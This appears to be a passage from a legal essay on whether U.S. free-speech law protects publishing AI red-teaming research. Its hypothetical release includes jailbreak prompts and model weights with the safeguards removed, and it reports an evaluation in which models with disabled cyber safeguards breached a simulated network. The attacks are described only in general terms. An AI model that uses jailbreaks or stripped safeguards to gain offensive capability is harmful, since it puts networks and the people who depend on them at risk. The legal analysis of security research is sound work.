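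He allows for exceptions. Someone might post weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win under a milder test. A ban on weights might also stop people from using a model at all. The government could not ban a video game on the grounds that nobody reads its object code, and the same might be true of a model. But he notes that most people use AI models over the internet without needing the weights. He also says he generally supports open models and that his objection is to the constitutional claim.

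The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, has called his case "a landmark case that resulted in establishing code as speech". If that were right, weights would only need to be code to count as speech. Rozenshtein thinks *Bernstein* established only that something can be both code and speech, and the limits Fletcher placed on her own opinion support his reading.

The lawyer Michel Paradis makes a more developed case for protecting weights in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts have generally let governments regulate the spread of instructions under intermediate scrutiny. But a large language model's weights encode a huge collection of human writing selected by people. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024),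 the Supreme Court described a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive activity, even where software does the curating. Paradis concludes that a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of large language models should face strict scrutiny. He limits the argument to language models and does not address models trained on, say, protein folding.

He answers the objection that nobody can read weights by comparing them to the pits on a compact disc and the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can read either. A digital image is also unreadable until software decodes it. He adds that weights reflect a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's, and the Chinese government audits training data for that reason.

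The comparison with the disc is the weak point. A player decoding a disc reproduces the song that the musician recorded, but a computer running a language model produces sentences that nobody chose, including many that its builders would reject. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts its source material far more than a compressed file does, but sees nothing in existing doctrine that makes this difference legally relevant. The line between data and instructions is also hard to draw. Another law professor, Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, deliberately calls weights "code" because they supply the rules that determine what a model produces. Defense Distributed had already tried a similar distinction. Its complaint described the gun files as "mere information stores" that do nothing until other software uses them, and the Third Circuit did not find this sufficient.

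Rozenshtein's argument is the stronger one for most releases of weights, but it has two weaknesses. He writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, whereas Krause reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer passes it to another. He would also deny coverage when a file's function outweighs its expression, but the Third Circuit excludes only purely functional code, so a plaintiff with a real scientific use for weights might still qualify for coverage there.

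### Weights are not outputs

Whether a model's weights are speech is a separate question from whether the text it produces is speech. Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers a question. The developers did not write the answer and could not have predicted it. He compares them to parents, who are not speaking when their child speaks. The user asked for something she had not thought of herself, and the model has no constitutional rights.

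Corbin Barthold (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Developers choose the training data and decide what the model should refuse to say, and he regards these as editorial choices like a newspaper's. He relies even more on the reader's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and Barthold argues that the same right covers reading what a chatbot writes. He criticises a Florida judge who declined in 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to accept that a language model's output is speech, in a case that later settled.

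Salib accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in listening to a speaker who has no First Amendment rights, but says that any "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest can justify restricting it. He would apply intermediate scrutiny when someone uses a model as a tool for her own writing. He and Barthold both start from the listener's interest but disagree about how much weight it deserves.

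This dispute matters less for the example release than one might expect. If the researcher quotes the model's answers in her paper, she has selected and published them, so she has rights as a speaker regardless of the model's status. The modified weights raise a separate question, because a right to read what a model writes does not obviously include a right to own a copy of the model. Rozenshtein's exception for bans that stop people from using a model could help her, because his reply that people can use models over the internet does not fit her case well. The hosted version refuses to give the answers that her altered copy gives. But those answers are also the government's reason for wanting to stop her.

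### Sorting the example release

Suppose a law forbade the researcher to post any of her four items. The table shows how each item would probably fare under each line of reasoning. It addresses only whether the First Amendment applies, so a "yes" does not mean that she would win.

| Item | *Bernstein* (withdrawn) | *Junger* | *Corley* | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
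| Test code (source code) | Yes, with evidence that researchers in the field read such code | Yes | Yes, as a message to other programmers | Yes, if she describes its expressive use |
| Jailbreak prompts | Probably, as English text | Not addressed, but probably yes | Yes for readers, no for the machine | Depends on how she presents them |
| Modified weights | Left open | Left open | Arguable, by analogy with object code | Probably not, unless she shows a real expressive use |

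The paper clearly counts as speech. The State Department eventually gave up its claim to control Bernstein's paper, and the Third Circuit's ruling does not apply to ordinary prose.

The test code would count as speech under *Junger* and probably elsewhere. Government lawyers might compare it to ransomware because it has a model try to break into a network. The researcher could answer that the code defines what she measured, since readers can check the scoring code to see whether "succeeded" means that the model took over the network or only found a way in. If she had to sue in Philadelphia, she should explain this in her complaint, name the file, and, as Bernstein did, add statements from colleagues who read such code.

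She should describe the modified weights just as carefully, because Krause asked for facts about particular files and the paper's protection will not extend to the weights. Her best argument is that the weights have scientific value, since other researchers could compare them with the originals to learn where in the model the safeguards sit. But Kerr's padlock example applies here too. Her colleagues would learn a great deal by taking the model apart, but they would be examining an object, not reading what she has to say. Her argument would be stronger if experts became able to read weights directly, as programmers read source code.

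The prompts are the hardest item to classify, because the same words can inform a person and operate a machine. *Corley* suggests a distinction between typing a prompt into a model, which addresses a computer and is not covered by the First Amendment, and posting it for colleagues, which addresses people. On that reading, a law against using jailbreaks would restrict only commands to machines, while a law against publishing them would restrict speech. The distinction is harder to apply when visitors to the researcher's website copy a prompt and paste it without reading it, as many will. The government would argue that this is like clicking on a program to start it, and that such an action does not turn a tool into speech.

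Fletcher's remark about computers that obey spoken commands is the best answer to this. She was replying to the argument that source code loses protection because it controls a machine directly. If that were right, the First Amendment would stop covering a sentence as soon as engineers built a machine that could act on it. "Open the front door" would be speech in a house with an ordinary lock but not in one with a voice-controlled lock. A passage from a published novel might happen to work as a jailbreak, and it would be absurd for the novel to lose its coverage as a result. The Amendment would cover less and less plain English as engineers built machines that were better at following it. Fletcher did not say that officials have no power over such speech, but her argument is a strong reason to decide first that prompts are speech and then consider what they do, as the Sixth Circuit recommended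 for source code.

Kerr would object that a jailbreak expresses only how to perform it. This may be true of some prompts. A string of characters that means nothing to a human reader, and works only because a model reacts to it, is more like a key than a sentence. But a readable prompt can support a claim about the model, such as that its restrictions weaken when a request looks like fiction. The exact wording is then the evidence, and a developer needs it to check the claim or fix the fault.

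Under the Third Circuit's factors, presentation could therefore decide whether the prompts count as speech. If the researcher prints them in an appendix, explains what each one was meant to test and reports how often it worked, she is writing for people, and the prompts are part of her argument. If she posts the same prompts as a bare file that a program feeds to the model one after another, the file looks much more like the aeronautical chart. This gives her some control over whether her work is covered, but she could also lose coverage through careless presentation. The distinction would also be easy to abuse, since someone who only wants to distribute working jailbreaks could add a few paragraphs of commentary.

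Even if the First Amendment covers the prompts, a court still has to choose a level of scrutiny, and *Corley* and *Chiles* support different levels. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit used intermediate scrutiny because the copyright statute was aimed at what the DVD program made a computer do. A government could defend a ban on jailbreaks on the same ground. But a readable prompt usually works because of its meaning, whereas the DVD program worked because it carried out the right calculation. To stop the prompt's effect on the model, the government has to forbid its content, which is a reason for strict scrutiny under Gorsuch's opinion in *Chiles*. The government's best reply would be that *Chiles* concerned the effect of words on a human listener, and that a law concerned only with their effect on software suppresses no one's ideas. Kagan's opinion suggests that at least two justices might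 be open to that argument.

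## When publishing help for wrongdoers can be punished

A researcher who persuades a court that her jailbreak prompts are speech can still face prosecution for posting them. The First Amendment lets the government punish some speech after publication, and people commit several ordinary crimes mainly by talking or writing. But the United States has no general crime of publishing dangerous information. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) quotes a 1997 report in which the Justice Department accepted that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful information they obtained lawfully, even "information that would be dangerous if used". A prosecutor therefore has to show that the researcher committed a specific offence, and most of the possible offences depend on what she intended or whom she knew she was helping.

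### Incitement and speech integral to crime

Incitement is the best-known of these offences but the least useful against research. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about possible revenge against the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. A man who shouts "burn it down" to an angry crowd outside a shop might meet that test. A researcher who publishes her files isn't urging anyone to do anything, and a criminal may not misuse them for months.

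The imminence requirement suits advocacy because, if there is time before the crime, other people can argue back and the listener can calm down. It works poorly for instructions because, as law professor Eugene Volokh points out in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), they appeal to people who plan, and a bomb recipe is as dangerous months before the explosion as the day before. Courts have generally applied a different doctrine to instructions.

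The doctrine of speech integral to criminal conduct comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). Unionised ice distributors had picketed a company to force it into an illegal business arrangement, and they argued that picketing was speech. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". If it did, the government could hardly enforce the laws against price-fixing, since companies fix prices by talking to each other. It is hard to distinguish speech that is integral to a crime from speech that is merely useful for one. For example, a bank robber's note to the cashier is part of the robbery, but nobody would prosecute the mapmaker whose road map helped him get away.

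Prosecutors usually link a publication to a crime by charging aiding and abetting, the offence of deliberately helping someone else commit a crime. The Ninth Circuit held in 1982 that a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail had no automatic First Amendment defence. In 1990 it rejected the same defence from people who had distributed a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets, because the program was "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity". In a case about tax-protest seminars, the court held that general complaints about unfair taxes raised a First Amendment question for the jury, but direct help with false returns did not.

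The charge therefore determines whether a prosecutor has to prove imminence, which is required for incitement but not for aiding. An essay excerpted by Reason (2026) objects to this and proposes that courts ask in every prosecution for speech whether the speech caused or obviously threatened serious social harm.

### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband, who wanted to inherit the boy's $2 million legal settlement, had hired him. Perry had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, reversed the dismissal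 in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997).

The ruling depended on unusual concessions, so it is less alarming for people who publish dangerous details than it looks. To get a quick decision on the First Amendment, Paladin agreed that the court could assume Paladin had intended to attract and assist criminals, had known they would use the book to plan murders, and had in fact assisted Perry. Luttig limited his holding to defendants who have the specific purpose of assisting and encouraging crime and who offer more than abstract advocacy. He added that addressing the general public does not excuse such a defendant.

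For everyone else, he thought the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse the information. Otherwise, people who publish to large, mixed audiences might withhold innocent and useful material. He decided only that the families' claim could go to trial, not that Paladin was liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, so the ruling stands in the Fourth Circuit but does not bind courts elsewhere.

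### Bomb recipes and support for terrorists

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to punish anyone who taught bomb-making and either intended or knew that the information would be used for a crime. An author with a million readers could arguably "know" this simply because a few of them are bound to be criminals. Congress repeatedly dropped the proposal, then passed a narrower version in 1999 after the Justice Department suggested changes.

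The resulting statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), applies to information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. It is a crime to distribute such information in either of two situations:

- The distributor intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, which roughly means one involving physical force against people or property.
- The distributor knows that the person receiving it intends to use it for such a crime.

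The maximum sentence is 20 years. The statute covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as bombs, so it could apply to a paper on how an AI model helps people make a pathogen. It would not normally apply to the example release, which is about breaking into computer networks. The statute has no exception for information already public, but an honest author who publishes to the world should be safe from it, because she does not intend a violent crime or know of any particular reader who does. Volokh cites a website operator who pleaded guilty under the statute in 2002 to distributing explosives information with criminal intent.

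Good intentions are a much weaker defence under the law against material support for terrorism. That law forbids knowingly giving a designated foreign terrorist organisation help such as training or expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach two such organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted their speech because of its content, but upheld it six to three. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help can free an organisation's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. The government has to prove only that the speaker knew about the organisation's designation or its terrorism.

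This ruling poses a limited threat to publication, because the majority read the law as covering only help given in coordination with a terrorist organisation or under its direction. Independent advocacy remained legal. A researcher who posts a paper on her website is not coordinating with anyone. But if she answered technical questions from a designated organisation, she would be at serious risk of prosecution, even if she only explained how to protect its own computers.

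### Two decisions that narrowed liability for helping

In 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases that make it harder to hold people responsible for aiding wrongdoing when they had only general knowledge of misuse. *Twitter v. Taamneh* followed a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, for which the Islamic State claimed responsibility. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because a defendant aids a wrong only by taking part in it consciously and culpably. The companies had treated the group's members like any other users, and the family had not connected the services closely enough to the attack.

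The Court left open the possibility of a different result when someone supplies unusually dangerous goods. It mentioned a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully need. A prosecutor might compare modified model weights to the morphine. But the drug company kept filling orders from the same suspicious customer, whereas the researcher would post her files without knowing who downloads them.

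*United States v. Hansen* concerned a man who took money from hundreds of noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become citizens through adult adoption. He challenged a federal law against "encouraging or inducing" people to enter or stay in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might apply to a grandmother who begs her grandson not to leave when he has no visa. By seven votes to two, the Court gave the words their narrower criminal-law meaning, so the law covers only someone who deliberately solicits or assists a particular violation. A court would probably read a vague law against "assisting" AI misuse in the same way. Neither *Hansen* nor *Taamneh* settles how far Congress could go with a clearer law, because *Taamneh* was not a First Amendment decision and the Court in *Hansen* avoided the problem by reading the statute narrowly.

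### Volokh's exceptions and the case for more restriction

These cases depend heavily on the publisher's purpose. Volokh thinks this is a mistake, because juries have to guess at purpose and two people can publish the same text for opposite reasons. After the lawsuit drove *Hit Man* off the market, free copies appeared online, many of them apparently posted by opponents of censorship. A law against intentional help could not punish those opponents, though their copies were as useful to a murderer as Paladin's.

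He would instead protect speech that helps criminals unless it falls within one of three exceptions:

- The speaker gives the information to a few people and knows that they are likely to use it for a crime.
- The information has virtually no lawful use, such as somebody else's computer password.
- The information helps to cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

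Volokh is confident about the exception for known criminals and tentative about the others, which he thinks would be hard to define and could grow. The legal scholar Steven Gey, whom Volokh quotes on his blog, notes that the proposal protects speech only as far as courts keep those exceptions narrow. Large cyberattacks, for example, would be hard to classify, because shutting down a region's hospitals might be comparable to a biological attack, while shutting down one company's email for a day plainly is not.

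Other scholars would allow more restriction. Luttig quotes Laurence Tribe's view that the law need not distinguish between selling a bomb to terrorists and publishing a manual that shows them how to build one. He also quotes Kent Greenawalt, who argued that factual statements made simply to get a crime committed add very little to anyone's general understanding. Applied to AI research, the argument would be that the public can debate whether a model is dangerous without seeing the prompts that bypass its safeguards, so withholding them would do little harm to public debate while denying attackers what they need. Salib, writing about laws on what AI models produce rather than what people publish, argues that such laws have to take effect well before a catastrophe, and that the *Brandenburg* test would make this difficult.

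Greenawalt's argument is strongest for speech like telling a burglar that a house will be empty on Friday. It is weaker for research, because other scientists and the model's developer may need the same details as the attacker. Volokh makes the same point about crime generally, arguing that people who know how criminals work can see which security holes to close. The two sides differ most over material that has some lawful use but mainly attracts criminals. Suppose nine in ten people who download a jailbreak want to misuse it and the tenth works for the model's developer. A law against instructions "mainly" useful for crime would cover the jailbreak, but Volokh's exception for information with virtually no lawful use would not.

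### Three ways to publish the same result

If the researcher posts only her paper, without the prompts and working details, she commits none of the offences above, because she has urged no crime and given criminals almost no help in carrying out an attack. This is true even if the paper inspires somebody to try one.

Now suppose she posts everything, including the prompts and the full attack sequence, for anyone to download, knowing that some readers will be criminals. This is the hardest case, but existing law would probably still protect her. Under *Hansen*, aiding means helping intentionally, *Taamneh* requires culpable participation, and Luttig doubted that general knowledge of misuse would be enough. Similarly, the Justice Department told the Ninth Circuit in 2003 that describing a security flaw could violate the federal computer-crime law only if the speaker meant to help people break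 in, not if she meant to get the flaw fixed. Volokh reports that the government asked the court to reverse a man's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that intent.

Evidence about her purpose could change the answer. If she advertised the files to would-be hackers, or wrote to a friend that she hoped someone would take down the network, she would look more like Paladin. She would also have trouble explaining why she printed a working password for a named hospital, which has no obvious research value. Congress could also pass a law against publishing such details, and courts would then have to decide whether the First Amendment allows it. The government's case for that law would be much stronger if the details enabled a biological attack.

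Finally, suppose she emails the same files to a man who has told her that he plans to attack a hospital's network. If he goes ahead, prosecutors could charge her with aiding and abetting, and a jury could infer from what she knew that she meant to help. Neither Volokh's view nor *Rice* would protect her. If the files explained how to make a biological weapon and the man planned to use one, section 842(p) would apply whether or not he carried out his plan. Sending him a link to her public website instead of an attachment would make little difference, because she would still be giving specific help to a particular person.

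Novelty also affects how much help she has given. Under North Dakota's criminal code, which Volokh cites, courts deciding whether a defendant's help was substantial must consider whether it was readily and lawfully available from others. Her copy of a jailbreak makes little difference to an attacker if ten websites already carry it, but it may be the only one available if she discovered the jailbreak last week and the developer has not yet fixed the model. However, novelty cannot replace proof of a guilty mind, and nearly all valuable research is new. It also makes no difference whether she or an AI system wrote the prompts. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that speech the Amendment does not protect, such as criminal solicitation, remains unprotected when an AI system produces it.

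### The Tornado Cash prosecution

The researcher's position would be worse if she also ran a service for the people who use her code. Roman Storm helped develop Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Federal prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He faced up to 45 years in prison, according to CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm's Criminal Case Will Proceed to Trial* (2024). He asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected his work on the software.

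Failla denied the motion to dismiss in September 2024. She gave her reasons by telephone and did not plan to publish a written opinion, but Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* quotes the transcript. She relied on the distinction in *Corley* between what code expresses and what it does. She said that using software to launder money and evade sanctions was "far from the expressive sort of coding that would merit First Amendment protection". According to The Block's *Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm to face trial*, she also described the government's aims as "wholly unrelated" to suppressing speech. That finding would support intermediate scrutiny if the First Amendment applied.

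Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that filed a brief for Storm, argues that *Corley* is no longer good law. It points out that in *Sorrell*, the case about doctors' prescribing data, neither the Second Circuit nor the Supreme Court asked whether the data were expressive enough to count as speech. But Coin Center concedes that neither court explicitly overruled *Corley*, and a trial judge in New York has to follow it until one of them does. The Third Circuit, in its 2026 ruling on printable guns, also read *Sorrell* much more narrowly than Coin Center does.

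In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed-business conspiracy but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The next month he asked Failla to overturn the conviction and acquit him of the other charges. Her ruling on code does not bind other courts. It concerned the alleged use of software in a continuing criminal scheme, so it would matter more to someone who jailbroke models for paying customers than to someone who posted code for colleagues to study.

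### Why a power to punish is not a power to license

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice White voted against stopping two newspapers from publishing classified documents, but Volokh cites his opinion as suggesting that the government could punish the publication of secret military plans after the fact.

The offences in this section help to explain the difference, because they usually depend on the author's purpose or what she knows about a particular recipient, which an official can't see by reading a manuscript. The researcher posts the same files publicly that she emails to the attacker. A jury can convict her for the email without restricting the public posting, because prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what she knew and intended. A licensing official has only the files, so to be sure of stopping the email he would have to block the public posting too.

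## When a court may stop publication in advance

The government can ask a court to stop a particular publication instead of setting up a licensing system. A judge can read the disputed text and hear from both sides, which is an improvement on a licensing official reviewing many manuscripts. But the judge usually has only days to predict what harm the text would do, and an order blocks publication in the meantime. The Supreme Court has said that judges may grant such orders only in exceptional cases, but the justices have never agreed on what makes a case exceptional.

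### Near v. Minnesota and the troopship

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a state law that let a judge permanently bar a newspaper from publishing "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" material if it had already published such material. The newspaper in the case had linked local officials to gangsters. As Justia explains, the publisher would have had to clear future issues with the judge or risk punishment for contempt (disobeying a court order). The majority called this "the essence of censorship" and said the proper remedy for abuse of press freedom was punishment after publication.

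Chief Justice Hughes left room for exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would doubt that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers. Judges have returned to this example ever since. Little has to happen between publication and harm, because an enemy who reads the date only has to send a submarine to the right place. Someone who wants to misuse a research paper usually has much more to do.

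### What the justices required in the Pentagon Papers case

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Its brief unsigned opinion held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a ban on publication, but did not explain what would have been enough. Each of the nine justices gave his own answer in a separate opinion.

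| Justices | When a court could stop publication |
|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | Never, or almost never |
| Brennan | Only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea |
| Stewart, joined by White | Only if disclosure will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people" |
| Marshall | Not when Congress has refused to forbid the publication; he set no standard of harm |
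| Burger, Harlan and Blackmun (dissenting) | Temporarily in this case, to give the courts more time; Harlan would then have left the judgement of harm largely to the heads of government departments |

Only White joined Stewart's opinion, and White's own opinion set no standard, but later judges and scholars often quote Stewart's wording as if the whole Court had adopted it. Mark and Scher, for example, attribute it to the unsigned opinion. There is still good reason to treat Stewart's test as the minimum, because Black, Douglas and Brennan would have demanded at least as much. An order that failed the test would therefore have lost five of the nine votes.

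The test is hard to pass. Stewart and White both voted to allow publication, even though they thought the government was right about the danger of some of the documents. White was confident that releasing those documents would do substantial damage, but he doubted that an order would achieve much, since the newspapers had already printed part of the material and many unauthorised people had access to the rest.

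White and Marshall also objected that Congress had not authorised the government to seek such an order. Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused in 1917 to let the President ban the publication of defence information in wartime, and in 1957 to make it a crime to disclose secret documents. He wrote that the government was not entitled to a power Congress had withheld just because it might find enforcing a court order more convenient than persuading a jury to convict. This left open how either justice would have voted if Congress had passed a law authorising such orders.

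### The hydrogen bomb article

Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act to control information about nuclear weapons and energy. The Act covers "restricted data", meaning all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of nuclear material or its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. A private author's own deductions can qualify as soon as he makes them, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

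In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Officials replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren forbade the magazine to publish the restricted data until he made a final decision in the case. He believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

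The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information in public sources. Warren concluded from the experts' statements that some of the essential concepts were not public. He added that a skilled author contributes something by recognising which public facts matter and putting them together. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country "move faster", and that speed could be critical, noting that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to change the outcome of the war.

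Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not prevent his order: the Vietnam documents were old, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and this time there was a statute. The statute is his best reason, because White and Marshall had found none in the earlier case. The second reason does not fit the opinions of Stewart and White, who had expected publication to cause real damage.

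He also said that the government had met Stewart's test, but this is doubtful. In his discussion he wrote that the article "could" help another country, while in his formal findings he wrote that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up other countries' weapons programmes. Brennan had specifically rejected predictions that publication "could" or "might" cause harm, and the danger from a faster weapons programme is much less immediate than the danger from a torpedo.

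A comparison of the two possible mistakes seems to have persuaded Warren. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a court could later lift the injunction. If he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be nuclear war. He was right that a published design cannot be recalled, but as a general rule his reasoning would let the government suppress almost anything by alleging a large enough disaster, however unlikely.

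Before he issued the injunction, Warren offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, led by a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court, and it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The offer failed. The injunction lasted until a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing the key information, and the government then dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October 1979, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

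As a result, no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. In *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Parker (2009) writes that the opinion still provides precedent for disputes over classification, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Despite the order, the secret came out in less than a year.

### A weekend order against three students

Judges have restrained research over much smaller dangers. Three MIT undergraduates found weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's transit agency, the MBTA. They planned to describe the flaws on 10 August 2008 at DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and advertised the talk with "Want free subway rides for life?" According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), they met the agency on 5 August, agreed to give it a summary of the flaws and removed that line from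 the advertisement. The agency sued them on 8 August.

On Saturday 9 August Judge Douglas Woodlock issued a ten-day emergency order forbidding the students to give anyone information that would materially help defeat the fare system's security. He thought the talk would break the federal computer-crime law by "transmitting" a damaging program, and that the students would be aiding any listener who then dodged fares. He acknowledged a possible First Amendment problem but said that "there's a balance that has to be drawn". He seems not to have applied Stewart's test, which lost subway fares could not have met.

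The agency had weakened its own case by putting the students' slides in the public court record. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the court papers contained enough detail for a reader to repeat the attack. The students' lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the talk would have left out key details, and that the flaw had existed before the students found it and would remain whether or not they discussed it.

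The agency then asked for a five-month order while it repaired the system. On 19 August another judge, George O'Toole, refused and lifted the existing order. He thought the computer-crime law probably applied to sending code to a computer, not to telling an audience about a security flaw. O'Toole said he reached that conclusion "without reference to the First Amendment", though the students' lawyers called the ruling a victory for free speech. The conference had ended before he ruled, so the students never gave their talk.

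A researcher may therefore have more to fear from a hurried judge than from the Supreme Court's test. A few days' delay can be enough to stop a conference talk. To prevent hasty orders, Justice Brennan would have required the government to prove its case before getting even a temporary order, but most of his colleagues did not adopt that rule.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher's proposal to classify AI research follows this nuclear model. They compare advanced chips to the fissile material in a bomb, and better algorithms to nuclear science. If Congress also copied the "born secret" rule, the researcher's paper in the example release could be classified from the moment she wrote it, even though she had never seen a government document.

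Classifying a document does not physically stop anyone from publishing it. The Vietnam history was already classified when the newspapers got it, and the government still had to go to court. The government could instead prosecute after publication, but Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid such trials because the evidence may reveal more secrets. An order blocking publication would be more attractive, but they conclude that it would be a "classic prior restraint", so the government would have to meet Stewart's test with hard evidence. In 1979, the government could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

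A classification law would improve the government's position somewhat, because White and Marshall objected that Congress had not acted. But the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Stewart expected courts to decide whether any such law was constitutional, and the votes of Black, Douglas and Brennan did not depend on whether one existed.

The secret would also be hard to define. The Atomic Energy Act covers a few kinds of device and material that private people rarely handle. A law about "methods that make AI models better at hacking" would cover tests that companies use to protect their own networks, along with much university teaching. White pointed out in 1971 that if a court upholds an order against secret material, it cannot describe the material in its opinion, so other authors learn little about what they may publish. AI researchers would have to guess which results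 resembled the suppressed one.

### Could the government stop the paper?

Suppose the researcher plans to post her paper on Friday, and on Wednesday the Justice Department asks a federal judge to stop her. The order would cover the paper, which reports what the model can do and how she measured it, but not the prompts or code. She has no secrecy agreement with the government, unlike former intelligence officers, whose contracts can require them to submit manuscripts for review. To meet Stewart's standard, the government must show that the harm would be grave and immediate, that this paper would cause it, and that an order would prevent it.

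To show that the potential harm is grave, the government would rely on *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, titled its blog post on the development *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

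The researcher's lawyers would answer that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These points limit what the test proves about the public version of the model. They would probably not stop a judge from finding the general danger grave, because criminals sometimes remove safeguards and a successful attack on a region's hospitals could kill people.

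Immediacy is harder to prove. The government could cite the National Cyber Security Centre's warning in November of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. This might persuade a judge who agreed with Warren that helping an enemy "move faster" is an immediate harm.

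But the same warning also supports the researcher's case. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability. If criminals are already succeeding with old weaknesses and widely available tools, it is difficult to show that their attacks depend on her paper. An earlier forecast also supports both sides. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes a June intelligence alert on AI's effect on cyberattack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months". That is urgent for someone who runs a hospital's computers, but Stewart and Brennan were thinking of damage that follows directly from publication. The December results, which are newer than both warnings, strengthen the case that the danger is growing, but they do not show that any particular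 paper would set off an attack.

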